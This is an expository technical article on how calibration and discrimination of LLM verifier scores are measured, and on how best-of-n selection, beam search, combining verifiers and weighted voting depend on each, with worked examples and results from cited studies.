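# Calibration of verifier scores and the uses that depend on it

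## What calibration is, how it differs from discrimination, and how to measure both

A verifier is a model that scores how likely an answer from another model, the generator, is to be correct. Both are usually large language models. When a generator can produce answers faster than anyone can check them, developers use a verifier to pick one answer from a batch, to decide whether an answer is good enough to show a user, or to supply the reward for training the generator further. The score is typically a number between 0 and 1, and people tend to read it as a probability. This reading is justified if the verifier is calibrated. The idea comes from weather forecasting, where a forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days for which she forecast a 70% chance of rain.

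### What the score is a probability of

Suppose a generator is given the problem of counting the whole numbers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by 3 or by 5. There are 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5, but six numbers are multiples of both, so the answer is 47. In ten attempts, the generator might answer 47 seven times and 53 three times, failing to subtract the six. A checker with access to the reference answer gives each response a correctness label, 1 for the 47s and 0 for the 53s. The verifier scores each response using only the problem and the response, without the reference answer. It might give 0.9 to one of the 47s and 0.6 to one of the 53s.

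The verifier in *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) is a language model that reads a programming agent's whole attempt at a task and outputs a single word, YES or NO. Its score is P(YES) / (P(YES) + P(NO)), where P(YES) and P(NO) are the probabilities the model gives the two words. This score is always between 0 and 1, but that doesn't guarantee that nine in ten of the attempts with a score of 0.9 are correct.

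Verifier scores can also estimate the probability of different events. *Mind the Generation Process* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three: that the generator will answer correctly given only the question, that it will do so given the question and part of a solution, and that a finished answer is correct. A finished answer of 53 is wrong whichever generator produced it. If the verifier sees only the opening line "there are 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5", the line is true, but there is no answer to judge yet. *Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) defines the success probability of such a partial solution as the chance that the generator, continuing from it, eventually reaches a correct answer. Scores from a process reward model (PRM), a verifier that scores the steps of a solution as well as or instead of the final answer, are usually interpreted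 this way when they are treated as probabilities.

Finished answers and partial solutions need different labels. A finished answer can be labeled with one comparison to the reference. For a partial solution, Han and colleagues sample several continuations and use the share that end correctly as the target, so seven successes in ten give a target of 0.7. A stronger generator might complete the same partial solution correctly every time, which would make the target 1. A score for a partial solution is therefore right or wrong only relative to a particular generator. A verifier that only looks for mistakes so far will score an error-free partial solution too high for the weaker generator.

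### Calibration and discrimination come apart

A verifier is calibrated if, for every score it gives, the share of correct answers among those with that score equals the score. For example, 80% of the answers it scores 0.8 must be correct. Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, write this condition as E[Y | f(X)] = f(X), where Y is the label and f(X) is the score. Calibration depends on the population of answers as well as the verifier, so a single answer cannot show that a score of 0.8 was miscalibrated, and a verifier can be calibrated on one set of problems but not on another.

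Discrimination is how well the scores separate correct answers from incorrect ones. It depends only on the order of the scores, so a monotone transformation, which changes their scale but keeps their order, does not affect it. Within-problem discrimination is how well the scores separate correct from incorrect answers to the same problem, for example whether the 47 scores higher than the 53.

A verifier can discriminate perfectly between correct and incorrect answers and still be badly calibrated. Suppose a verifier gives every answer a score between 0.90 and 0.99 and always scores correct answers above incorrect ones. If the generator is right half the time, the scores are far too high, and anyone who reads them as probabilities will believe that even the wrong answers are at least 90% likely to be correct. But anyone who samples several answers to a problem and keeps the highest-scoring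 one will get a correct answer whenever the sample contains one.

*Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues, 2025) describes the other verifier in a thought experiment. Every problem is either easy or hard, and the generator answers easy problems correctly 95% of the time and hard ones 5% of the time. The verifier gives a score of 0.95 to every answer to an easy problem and 0.05 to every answer to a hard one. It is perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing between two answers to the same problem, because both always get the same score.

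The ranker's defect is easier to fix. Anyone with a few labelled answers can find the threshold that separates correct answers from incorrect ones, then replace scores above it with 1 and scores below it with 0. Transforming the two-value verifier's scores cannot help it distinguish between answers to the same problem, because answers with equal scores will still have equal scores afterwards. It would need new information about the answers.

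### The measures, computed on ten answers

The table below shows three verifiers' scores for ten answers, five to an easy problem and five to a hard one. Four of the answers to the easy problem are correct, and one of the answers to the hard problem is correct. The base rate, the share of correct answers, is therefore 0.8 on the easy problem, 0.2 on the hard one and 0.5 overall. The ordinary verifier makes some mistakes of every kind. The ranker is the one just described. The two-value verifier here uses 0.8 and 0.2 instead of 0.95 and 0.05, since five answers cannot be 95% correct.

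| Answer | Problem | Label | Ordinary | Ranker | Two-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | easy | 1 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.8 |
| 2 | easy | 1 | 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.8 |
| 3 | easy | 1 | 0.9 | 0.97 | 0.8 |
| 4 | easy | 1 | 0.6 | 0.96 | 0.8 |
| 5 | easy | 0 | 0.6 | 0.94 | 0.8 |
| 6 | hard | 1 | 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.2 |
| 7 | hard | 0 | 0.9 | 0.93 | 0.2 |
| 8 | hard | 0 | 0.2 | 0.92 | 0.2 |
| 9 | hard | 0 | 0.2 | 0.91 | 0.2 |
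| 10 | hard | 0 | 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.2 |

**Expected calibration error (ECE)** is the most common measure of miscalibration. One divides the range of scores into bins, compares the share of correct answers in each bin, acc(b), with the mean score in it, conf(b), and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers n(b) that it holds out of N:

ECE = Σ (n(b) / N) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|, summed over the bins b.

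With ten bins of width 0.1, the ordinary verifier's scores fall into three. Four answers score 0.9 and three of them are correct, a gap of 0.15 between score and accuracy. Two score 0.6 and one is correct, a gap of 0.10. Four score 0.2 and one is correct, a gap of 0.05. The average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin, is (4 × 0.15 + 2 × 0.10 + 4 × 0.05) / 10 = 0.10.

**The Brier score** needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between score s and label y:

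Brier = (1/N) Σ (s − y)².

For the ordinary verifier it comes to 0.212. Lower is better, but the number mixes several things, and a decomposition that the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973 takes them apart. Write f(s) for the share of correct answers among those with score s, and ȳ for the overall base rate. Then Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty, where

reliability = (1/N) Σ (s − f(s))²,

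resolution = (1/N) Σ (f(s) − ȳ)²,

uncertainty = ȳ(1 − ȳ).

Reliability is the squared distance between scores and observed frequencies, so lower is better, and a calibrated verifier has a reliability of zero. Resolution measures how far the frequencies for the different scores lie from the base rate, and higher is better. Uncertainty depends only on the answers. For the ordinary verifier, reliability is 0.012, resolution is 0.050 and uncertainty is 0.250, which gives a Brier score of 0.012 − 0.050 + 0.250 = 0.212.

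**AUROC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) defines it as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. A tie counts as half. Five correct and five incorrect answers make 25 pairs, and the ordinary verifier ranks 18.5 of them correctly, so its AUROC is 0.74, compared with 0.5 for chance.

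**Within-problem discrimination** uses only pairs of answers to the same problem:

WPD = (pairs in which the correct answer has the higher score) / (all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer), with both counts summed over problems.

Taubenfeld and colleagues, who introduced the measure, define it with a strict inequality, so a tie counts as zero. The figures here count a tie as half, so that a verifier with no information scores 0.5, as it does on AUROC. Each of the two problems has four pairs. The ordinary verifier scores 3.5 on the easy problem and 1.5 on the hard one, for a total of 5 out of 8, or 0.625. Because the measure sums over pairs, problems with more pairs get more weight. With 30 answers per problem, a problem with 15 correct answers has 225 pairs, one with 29 correct has 29, and one that the generator always or never solves has none.

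| Measure | Ordinary | Ranker | Two-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, ten bins (lower is better) | 0.100 | 0.445 | 0 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.212 | 0.424 | 0.160 |
| Reliability (lower is better) | 0.012 | 0.424 | 0 |
| Resolution (higher is better) | 0.050 | 0.250 | 0.090 |
| Uncertainty | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.74 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Within-problem discrimination (higher is better) | 0.625 | 1 | 0.5 |

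The Brier score ranks the two-value verifier first and the ranker last, while within-problem discrimination reverses the order. AUROC only partly guards against overrating the two-value verifier. It gives that verifier 0.80, ahead of the ordinary one, because most of the 25 pairs compare an answer to an easy problem with an answer to a hard one. With the original scores of 0.95 and 0.05, and equal numbers of easy and hard answers, AUROC rises to 0.95 while within-problem discrimination stays at 0.5. A verifier can therefore get a high AUROC on a pooled set of problems just by recognising which problems are hard.

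Any ten distinct scores would have given the same resolution as the ranker's, 0.250. Prati and Johari (2026), in *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking*, point out that when no two answers share a score, f(s) is just the label of the one answer at s. Resolution then equals uncertainty and reliability equals the whole Brier score, even for scores drawn at random. They and Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, recommend estimating f by isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting curve that never falls as the score rises. Random scores would lose most of their apparent resolution under that constraint, but the ranker keeps all of its 0.250 because its labels go from 0 to 1 as the score rises.

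### Ways to get a misleading number

A verifier can have zero calibration error and still be unable to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. If it gives 0.5 to all ten answers in the table, they all fall into one bin with an accuracy of 0.5, so ECE is zero. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes this case and reports AUROC alongside ECE because of it. The Brier decomposition also shows the problem, because resolution is zero. Reliability is zero too, so the Brier score equals the uncertainty term, 0.25.

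A method can improve calibration while weakening discrimination. *Multi-Agent Reasoning with Consistency Verification Improves Uncertainty Calibration in Medical MCQA* (2026) examined a verification step for models that answer multiple-choice medical questions. The step pulled all confidence scores toward the model's actual accuracy, and ECE improved strongly. But AUROC, which measures discrimination, fell by between 0.018 and 0.064 on three of the four datasets, a loss that ECE alone would not have shown.

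Pooling can hide calibration errors. The same constant verifier is 0.3 too low on the easy problem and 0.3 too high on the hard one, and the errors cancel when the two are pooled. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues, 2019) reports a milder version of this in image classifiers. For one recalibration method on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, pooling the ten kinds of object gave an ECE of 0.0070, while computing ECE for each kind and averaging gave 0.0212. For a verifier, the natural subgroups are levels of difficulty, subject areas and generators.

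Cancellation can happen inside a bin too, so the choice of bins can decide which verifier looks better. Another verifier might give 0.2 to all the hard answers among the ten. Among the easy ones, it might give 0.95 to two, of which one is correct, and 0.7 to the other three, all correct. With two bins, split at 0.5, the upper bin has a mean score of 0.8 and an accuracy of 0.8, the lower bin matches as well, and ECE is zero. With ten bins, the two groups of easy answers fall into separate bins and ECE rises to 0.18. The ordinary verifier has an ECE of 0.10 either way, so it looks worse than this one with two bins but better with ten.

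Adding bins also makes the measurement noisier, because each bin holds fewer answers. If a perfectly calibrated verifier gives ten answers a score of 0.5, the gap between that score and the fraction correct will average about 0.12 by chance. With a hundred answers, the average gap falls to 0.04. The practical effect varies. Nixon and colleagues compared how different calibration measures rank the same models. Among measures with evenly spaced bins, the mean rank correlation was 0.58 on CIFAR-10 and only 0.16 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, where 1 would mean identical rankings. In contrast, *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (2026) recomputed ECE with 20, 30, 40 and 50 bins for models that label the parts of an image, and the ranking of methods did not change. Image segmentation supplies a great many predictions, so the same stability should not be expected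 from a test set of a few hundred scored answers.

There is also a limit on how accurately calibration error can be estimated, however the bins are chosen. Chatterjee and Barber restate a theorem about the squared version of ECE. If a verifier's scores can take every value in some interval around c, then for any estimator, the worst-case gap between its expected value and the true calibration error is at least c(1 − c)/2. Around c = 0.5 that is 0.125, and it does not shrink with more data. This is roughly because almost every answer on a continuous scale has its own score, and a single label gives almost no information about how often answers with that score are correct. Without further assumptions, labels at neighbouring scores give no information about it either.

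Every usable estimate of calibration error relies on an assumption about answers with similar scores. Binning treats scores in the same bin as interchangeable. Isotonic regression assumes that a higher score never means a lower chance of being correct. Chatterjee and Barber sort the answers by score, multiply each answer's error (y − s) by that of the next, and average the products, which tends to cancel chance errors and leave systematic ones. In expectation, their measure never exceeds the true squared calibration error, and it falls well below it only where the frequency of correct answers changes sharply between nearby scores. Assuming that there are no such sharp changes is mild for most verifiers, but a calibration error reported to three decimals from a few hundred answers still deserves some suspicion.

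### Three signals with the same calibration error

*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) reports a case in which ECE was equal but discrimination was very unequal. The study tested five Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on factual questions and maths problems, and took three confidence signals from each. Stated confidence is a verbal label that the model chooses, from "certain" to "no idea", converted to a number. The probe is a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations before the model answers. Agreement is how closely ten sampled answers match. These are a generator's signals about itself and no separate verifier is involved, but ECE and discrimination are calculated in the same way.

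The team had registered in advance the prediction that agreement would be best calibrated and stated confidence worst. The data refuted it. On the pooled test questions ECE was 0.036 for stated confidence, 0.037 for the probe and 0.043 for agreement, and the 95% interval for the difference between best and worst ran from −0.016 to 0.027. By this measure nobody could tell the signals apart. The pooled figures covered different questions for each signal, however, so Ghosh and colleagues also computed everything on the 842 questions for which all three were available:

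| Signal | ECE, 10 bins | ECE, 15 bins | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.033 | 0.037 | 0.0017 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.034 | 0.050 | 0.0022 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement | 0.068 | 0.070 | 0.0081 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Here agreement has about twice the calibration error of stated confidence and about twice the resolution. In the Brier score, agreement loses 0.006 on reliability and gains 0.032 on resolution. Stated confidence had a low ECE because it stayed near the base rate, which was 28% on these questions. The 842 questions came from ten combinations of model and task, and in nine of them the calibrated version of stated confidence never rose above 0.5. The table also shows that the comparison depends on the number of bins. With ten bins the probe is level with stated confidence, and with 15 it looks clearly worse.

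The parts do not add up exactly. For stated confidence, an uncertainty of 0.202 less 0.032 plus 0.002 gives 0.172, not the reported 0.171. Prati and Johari explain that such gaps arise because a binned decomposition is exact only when each score is first replaced by the average of its bin.

The result comes from small models in one family, and the matched questions come from only ten of the study's thirty combinations. Resolution is also pooled across tasks, so it rises when a signal tells easy tasks from hard ones. The two-to-one ratio is therefore no evidence about choosing between answers to the same problem. The result is still solid evidence that signals with nearly equal ECE can differ greatly in usefulness. Dedicated verifiers can also be close on one measure and far apart on others. Shum and colleagues trained two that raised a programming agent's success rate by 4.7 and 4.5 percentage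 points when they chose among its attempts, but the verifiers' AUROCs differed by 0.095 and one had three times the calibration error of the other. Taubenfeld and colleagues compared four confidence methods and found that the best calibrated was the worst at telling apart answers to the same question.

### A test for each use

Which measure matters depends on how the scores will be used. If a change to the scores can destroy a property without changing the resulting decision, that use does not need the property.

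Applying a strictly increasing transformation to the scores leaves within-problem discrimination unchanged, even if the transformation differs for each problem. AUROC is unchanged if the same transformation is applied to all problems. Calibration is lost if a calibrated verifier's scores change and different scores remain different, because the fraction of correct answers in each score group stays the same. It can be preserved only if some scores merge and each merged group receives the average of its old scores, weighted by the number of answers. For example, suppose a calibrated verifier scores easy answers 0.95 and an equal number of hard answers 0.05. Giving them all 0.5 preserves calibration but removes all discrimination between them.

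Uses of verifier scores differ in which changes to the scores leave the result the same. Picking the highest-scoring answer to a problem depends only on the order of that problem's scores, so each problem's scores could be rescaled separately, and the same answer would win as long as the order is kept. This is why Park and colleagues say that selecting the best of several answers does not require calibration. If every answer above a threshold is accepted, applying one increasing transformation to all problems does no harm as long as the threshold moves with it, but using a different transformation for each problem can change which answers are accepted. Voting with scores as weights also depends on the sizes of the scores. Suppose two responses give 53 with a score of 0.5 each and one gives 47 with a score of 0.9. Then 53 wins by 1.0 to 0.9. Squaring the scores keeps their order, but 47 now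 wins by 0.81 to 0.5. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number does not change the winner, but it can change the result of a rule that uses the score as a probability to compute how many more answers to draw. In reinforcement learning, where the score serves as a reward, the effect of changing the scores depends on the training algorithm. If the algorithm subtracts the average reward of a group of responses, adding a constant to every score has no effect, while stretching the scores enlarges the updates unless the algorithm also divides by their spread.

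## Picking the highest-scoring answer

In best-of-n, the generator writes n complete answers to a problem, the verifier scores each one, and the system returns the answer with the highest score. Step-level beam search makes the same kind of selection while the generator is still writing the answers. In the version Park and colleagues describe, the generator writes M candidate next steps for each of K partial solutions, a PRM scores all K × M extended solutions, and the K with the highest scores go into the next round. With K = 8 and M = 8, as in their experiments, the PRM scores 64 candidates in each round and the search drops 56.

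### Only the order of the scores matters

Let s₁, …, sₙ be the scores of the answers to one problem, and let g be any strictly increasing function, so that g(a) > g(b) whenever a > b. If answer i alone has the highest score, then sᵢ > sⱼ for every other answer j, so g(sᵢ) > g(sⱼ) and answer i still has the highest score after applying g. Two answers tie after the transformation exactly when they tied before it. Since the argument only compares answers to the same problem, g can differ from problem to problem.

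The same argument applies to each round of beam search. Beam search keeps the top K candidates, which depend only on the order of the scores, so it keeps the same K under the original and transformed scores. With the same random draws, the generator writes the same continuations, and the next round starts from the same candidates. The function can change between rounds, as long as the same function is applied to every candidate within a round.

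Here are four answers to the question of how many numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or 5, with their scores and three transformations of each score. The log-odds of a score s are ln(s/(1 − s)).

| Answer | Correct | Score s | s² | Log-odds | 0.98 + s/100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47 | yes | 0.9 | 0.81 | 2.20 | 0.989 |
| 53 | no | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.986 |
| 47 | yes | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.985 |
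| 53 | no | 0.2 | 0.04 | −1.39 | 0.982 |

The first 47 wins in every column, even the last, where the two wrong answers also score above 0.98.

Verifiers can work for selection in practice even when they are badly miscalibrated. Park and colleagues tested a PRM on problems from the AIME, a hard maths competition, with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as the generator. The PRM's scores for partial solutions had an ECE of 0.51, about the same as giving every attempt a score of 1 when half of them fail. Using the PRM to pick the best of 64 answers still raised accuracy from 14.1% to 26.7%, though on only 60 problems. The selected answer's score will usually overstate its chance of being correct, but this doesn't affect best-of-n, which only compares scores.

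### What the accuracy does depend on

No verifier can pick a correct answer from a batch that has none. If each answer to a problem is correct with probability p, the base rate, the chance of at least one correct answer among n is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Using an average base rate in this formula can give a result that is far too high. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives the example of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which gets 27% of its attempts right on a set of 128 maths problems. If the problems were all equally hard, ten attempts would include a correct one 96% of the time. The actual figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the problems.

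When there is something to find, the verifier's ROC curve determines how often it finds it. For any threshold, let F be the false-positive rate, the share of incorrect answers at or above the threshold, and T the true-positive rate, the share of correct answers there. The ROC curve plots T against F as the threshold falls from the top of the scale to the bottom. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, prove that best-of-n accuracy on a single problem depends only on the base rate and this curve. With two samples, the formula is

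accuracy = p² + 2p(1 − p) × AUROC.

Both answers are correct with probability p². Exactly one is correct with probability 2p(1 − p), and the verifier then scores the correct answer higher with a probability equal to the AUROC for that problem. Within-problem discrimination is the average of this AUROC over problems.

For larger n, let ψ(F) be the chance that a random answer scores below the threshold with false-positive rate F, which is (1 − p)(1 − F) + p(1 − T(F)). Then

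accuracy = 1 − n(1 − p) ∫ ψ(F)ⁿ⁻¹ dF, integrated from F = 0 to 1.

The subtracted term is the probability that a wrong answer wins. Any of the n answers could be the winner, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, and the other n − 1 must all score below it. As n grows, ψ(F)ⁿ⁻¹ becomes negligible except where ψ is largest, near F = 0, so only the start of the curve still matters. If the curve starts at the origin with slope T′(0), accuracy tends to

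p·T′(0) / (p·T′(0) + 1 − p).

If it starts above the origin, some correct answers outscore every wrong one, and accuracy tends to 1.

Two verifiers show how much this matters. Suppose half of all answers are correct. Verifier A puts half of the correct answers at the top, Verifier B puts half of the wrong answers at the bottom, and each ranks the rest at random. Both have an AUROC of 0.75.

| Samples | 1 | 2 | 4 | 16 | Limit |
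|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier A | 0.500 | 0.625 | 0.789 | 0.993 | 1 |
| Verifier B | 0.500 | 0.625 | 0.664 | 0.667 | 0.667 |

Verifier B is good at rejecting bad answers, but it can't rank the answers it doesn't reject, and four samples almost always include at least one of those. Testing both verifiers with two samples would show no difference between them.

More samples can even lower accuracy. If 1% of a generator's answers are wrong but get the highest score, a batch of four will contain at least one of them about 4% of the time, and a batch of 300 about 95%. Dorner and colleagues show that accuracy can fall like this only if the verifier's ROC curve is not concave, meaning its slope increases somewhere.

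They also prove that results at small n do not, in general, determine the limit. For any verifier whose limit is below 1, other verifiers match it as closely as one likes up to any chosen n and then approach 0 or 1. In a milder example from their experiments, several verifiers performed almost identically up to three samples on one question from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and then diverged. Extrapolation can still work. Iyengar fitted a power law to between two and six attempts by a coding agent at real software issues, and it predicted best-of-n accuracy up to 16 attempts with an average error of 1.6 percentage points. A model based on the theory of score distributions, fitted to the same attempts, missed by 3.3 points. This doesn't contradict the proof, which concerns the worst case, and 16 attempts is a short extrapolation.

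Applying the theory requires ROC curves for individual problems, because pooling results across problems can make a verifier look better than it is. On the same software issues, Iyengar measured an AUROC of 0.79 across all tasks but 0.75 within tasks.

Beam search ranks candidates many times, so mistakes have more chances to do damage. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* warns that seemingly harmless errors in a step verifier can grow into complete failures during generation. If each round has a 97% chance of keeping at least one partial solution that can still succeed, and the rounds are independent, the search will still have such a solution after 20 rounds only 54% of the time.

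### Ties at the top of the scale

The proof needs g to be strictly increasing. Rounding and clipping never reverse the order of two scores, but they can make the scores equal, so the verifier no longer ranks one answer above the other. Computer arithmetic can also create unintended ties. The YES-or-NO score of Shum and colleagues is the logistic function of log P(YES) − log P(NO). The logistic function is strictly increasing, but in 32-bit arithmetic, differences of 20 and 30 both give a score of exactly 1. Ranking by the difference itself avoids these ties.

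Iyengar derives best-of-n accuracy for a system that breaks ties at random. As n grows, accuracy approaches the share of correct answers among those with the top score. Suppose the base rate is 0.5, and the verifier gives its maximum score to 60% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. Then 30% of all answers are correct and get the maximum score, and another 10% are wrong and get it, so accuracy levels off at 75%. In a batch of 16, about six answers will tie for first place on average. A finer scale might separate them, and Dorner and colleagues got one by having their verifiers rate each answer from 0 to 10 five times and averaging the ratings.

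Ties can also spoil the measurement of best-of-n. *V-STaR* (2024) gives a formula for estimating the accuracy of best-of-k from a larger set of N scored answers, without simulating the draws. Sort the answers from highest score to lowest, number them from 0, and let αᵢ be 1 if answer i is correct and 0 otherwise. Then

best-of-k = Σ C(N − i − 1, k − 1) αᵢ / C(N, k), summed over i,

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The numerator counts the batches of k in which a correct answer ranks highest. For the four answers in the table above, the sorted labels are 1, 0, 1, 0, so best-of-2 is (3 + 1)/6, or 0.67. The scores themselves never enter the formula. But it assumes that no two are equal. If clipping gave the top 47 and the top 53 the same score, the formula would return 0.67 or 0.50, depending on which one the sorting routine happened to put first. The correct figure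 with random tie-breaking is 0.58.

### Combining several scores into one

When answers are ranked by a sum or average of several scores, the scale of each score can change which answer wins. Suppose one verifier scores answers from 0 to 1 and another from 0 to 10. The answer 47 gets 0.9 from the first and 6 from the second, while the answer 53 gets 0.2 and 7. If the scores are added, 53 wins by 7.2 to 6.9. Dividing the second verifier's scores by ten before adding doesn't change how that verifier ranks the answers, but 47 now wins by 1.5 to 0.9.

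Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, faced this problem with 33 verifiers. Some were reward models, which output a continuous quality score, and others were language models prompted to act as judges, which mostly give discrete verdicts. The verifiers' success rates also differed by up to 37.5 percentage points. Their system, Weaver, normalises the scores, converts each one to a yes or no vote and drops the least reliable verifiers. It then weights each remaining vote by the verifier's estimated accuracy.

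The weights come from Bayes' rule. If a verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, its acceptance adds ln(0.9/0.2) = 1.50 to an answer's log-odds of being correct. Acceptance by a verifier with rates of 60% and 50% adds only 0.18, less than an eighth as much, but a plain average would count the two equally. Weaver estimates these rates using labelled answers for only 1% of the test set, to find the base rate. If verifiers make their mistakes independently, how often each pair agrees depends only on their accuracies and the base rate, so with enough pairs one can solve for the accuracies.

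Weaver picked one of the 100 answers that Llama 3.3 70B gave to each question in four sets covering maths, science and general knowledge. Its average accuracy was 87.7%, against 69.1% for a plain average of ten reward models that rank highly on a public leaderboard. A perfect verifier would have reached 91.9%. Most of the 18.6-point gain can't be credited to the weighting alone, because the two methods used different verifiers. When Saad-Falcon and colleagues gave both methods the same verifiers, Weaver's advantage was between 2.4 and 10.1 points. Of the ways they tried to put the scores on a common scale, converting them to yes or no votes worked best.

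The independence assumption is doubtful. Iyengar found that, among eight judges from Weaver's public data, a third of the wrong answers to one set of maths problems were marked correct by at least six. Picking by Weaver's combined score was still 86–93% accurate on those problems. But on 646 questions from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it was only about 43% accurate, less than the 46–49% from a single call to one randomly chosen judge. Saad-Falcon and colleagues had reported 72.1% on the GPQA Diamond subset, but they used a newer generator and more samples, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Still, the gap is large enough that it would be wise to test a combined score on a few labelled problems before relying on it.

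Calibration puts verifier scores on a common scale, so a score of 0.8 means the same thing from every verifier. Yes-or-no votes with suitable weights also provide a common scale.

A single PRM raises the same issue when a system combines its step scores into one score per solution. Suppose one solution has step scores of 0.95 and 0.5, and another has 0.75 and 0.75. The second has the higher average, 0.75 to 0.725, but squaring every step score puts the first ahead, 0.576 to 0.563. Multiplying step scores has a similar weakness, and it also penalises long solutions. Ten steps at 0.95 have a product of 0.60, slightly below the 0.61 for three steps at 0.85. If the PRM were more confident, with the log-odds of every step doubled, the ten-step solution would win by 0.97 to 0.91. Ranking solutions by their lowest or last step score avoids the problem, because applying a strictly increasing function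 to every step score leaves both rankings unchanged.

### When a verifier beats a majority vote

A system can also select an answer without a verifier, by returning the most common final answer. Korman (2026), in *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data*, compared this method with picking the highest-scoring answer, using a small generator, Qwen3-0.6B. The verifier is a second model trained to reconstruct the generator's reasoning from the question and the final answer. Its score is the average log-probability per token that it assigns to the reasoning, given the answer. This score can rank answers, but calibration doesn't apply to it because it is not a probability that the answer is correct.

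Korman tested it on GSM8K and on Countdown, a puzzle where the solver combines four given numbers into an expression that equals a target. The generator produced 32 answers to each problem. The results cover only problems where the 32 included both correct and incorrect answers, because the choice of method makes no difference on the others.

| Problems | Number | Verifier | Majority vote | Random pick |
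|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, all mixed | 3,483 | 96.9% | 75.3% | 56.1% |
| Countdown, correct answers in the minority | 1,387 | 92.9% | 38.8% | 19.6% |
| Countdown, correct answers in the majority | 2,096 | 99.5% | 99.1% | 81.6% |
| GSM8K, all mixed | 472 | 76.5% | 75.4% | 63.8% |
| GSM8K, correct answers in the minority | 141 | 38.3% | 19.3% | 21.7% |
| GSM8K, correct answers in the majority | 331 | 92.7% | 99.7% | 84.8% |

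Nearly all of the verifier's advantage over voting comes from problems where most of the answers are wrong. Where most are right, voting is already close to perfect, and the verifier adds nothing or, on GSM8K, does harm. On that benchmark, it gains about 27 problems over voting where most answers are wrong and loses about 23 where most are right, an overall difference that Korman considers within noise.

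The result on Countdown is much better, probably in part because each answer is a whole arithmetic expression, which gives the verifier far more information than the single number that answers a GSM8K question. Korman also checked whether the verifier was simply favouring short reasoning, since long attempts at Countdown often fail. Picking the shortest attempt got 86.9%, well above the vote but ten points below the verifier.

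## Weighting votes by verifier score

Weighted majority voting takes into account both how well responses scored and how many of them agree. The system turns each response's score into a weight, adds up the weights for each distinct final answer, and returns the answer with the largest total. If all the weights are equal, this is a plain majority vote. If the top-scoring response outweighs all the others combined, it is the same as best-of-n, which picks the highest-scoring response. Between these extremes, the winner depends on how much more a response scored 0.9 counts than one scored 0.6, which can't be determined from the order of the scores alone.

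### Deriving the best weight

In *Optimal Aggregation of LLM and PRM Signals for Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2025) derive the weights that make the vote most likely to return the correct answer. Suppose a generator has written several responses to a problem with m candidate final answers. Each response is correct with probability q, and a wrong response is equally likely to give any of the other m − 1 answers. Let f₁(p) be the probability that a correct response gets the score p, and f₀(p) the probability that a wrong one does.

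Take one of the candidates, A, and suppose it is the true answer. Then every response that gave A is correct and every other response is wrong. A response with score p that gave A contributes a probability of q × f₁(p). A response that gave some other answer contributes (1 − q)/(m − 1) × f₀(p). If the responses are independent, the probability of the whole batch is the product of these contributions, and its logarithm is a sum:

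log P(batch | A) = Σ log[q f₁(p)], over the responses that gave A, + Σ log[(1 − q) f₀(p)/(m − 1)], over the rest.

Now subtract the total that would result if every response in the batch were wrong. That total is the same for every candidate, so subtracting it doesn't change which candidate comes out on top. The terms for the other responses cancel, and each response that gave A leaves behind

w(p) = log[f₁(p)/f₀(p)] + log[q(m − 1)/(1 − q)].

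If all candidate answers are equally likely initially, the most probable answer is the one whose responses have the largest total weight. Each response's weight has two parts. The verifier's part measures how much more likely a correct response is than a wrong one to receive that score, and the generator's part increases with the generator's reliability.

The formula simplifies if the verifier is calibrated on this particular problem, so that a share p of the responses to it with score p are correct. By Bayes' rule, the odds that such a response is correct are

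p/(1 − p) = q/(1 − q) × f₁(p)/f₀(p).

Substituting this into the weight gives

w(p) = log[p/(1 − p)] + log(m − 1).

The best weight is therefore the log-odds of the score plus a constant. Because q, f₁ and f₀ no longer appear in the formula, a voter with a calibrated score doesn't need to estimate them.

The weight is zero at p = 1/m, the accuracy of a random guess among the candidates. Below that, a vote counts against its own answer. The constant log(m − 1) is added once per response, so it favours answers with more votes. Suppose two responses give A with a score of 0.3 each and one gives B with a score of 0.5. If A and B are the only candidates, A's total is −1.69 and B's is 0, so B wins. With eleven candidates, each response's weight rises by log 10, or 2.30, and A wins by 2.91 to 2.30, because two responses are unlikely to give the same wrong answer by chance when there are ten wrong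 answers.

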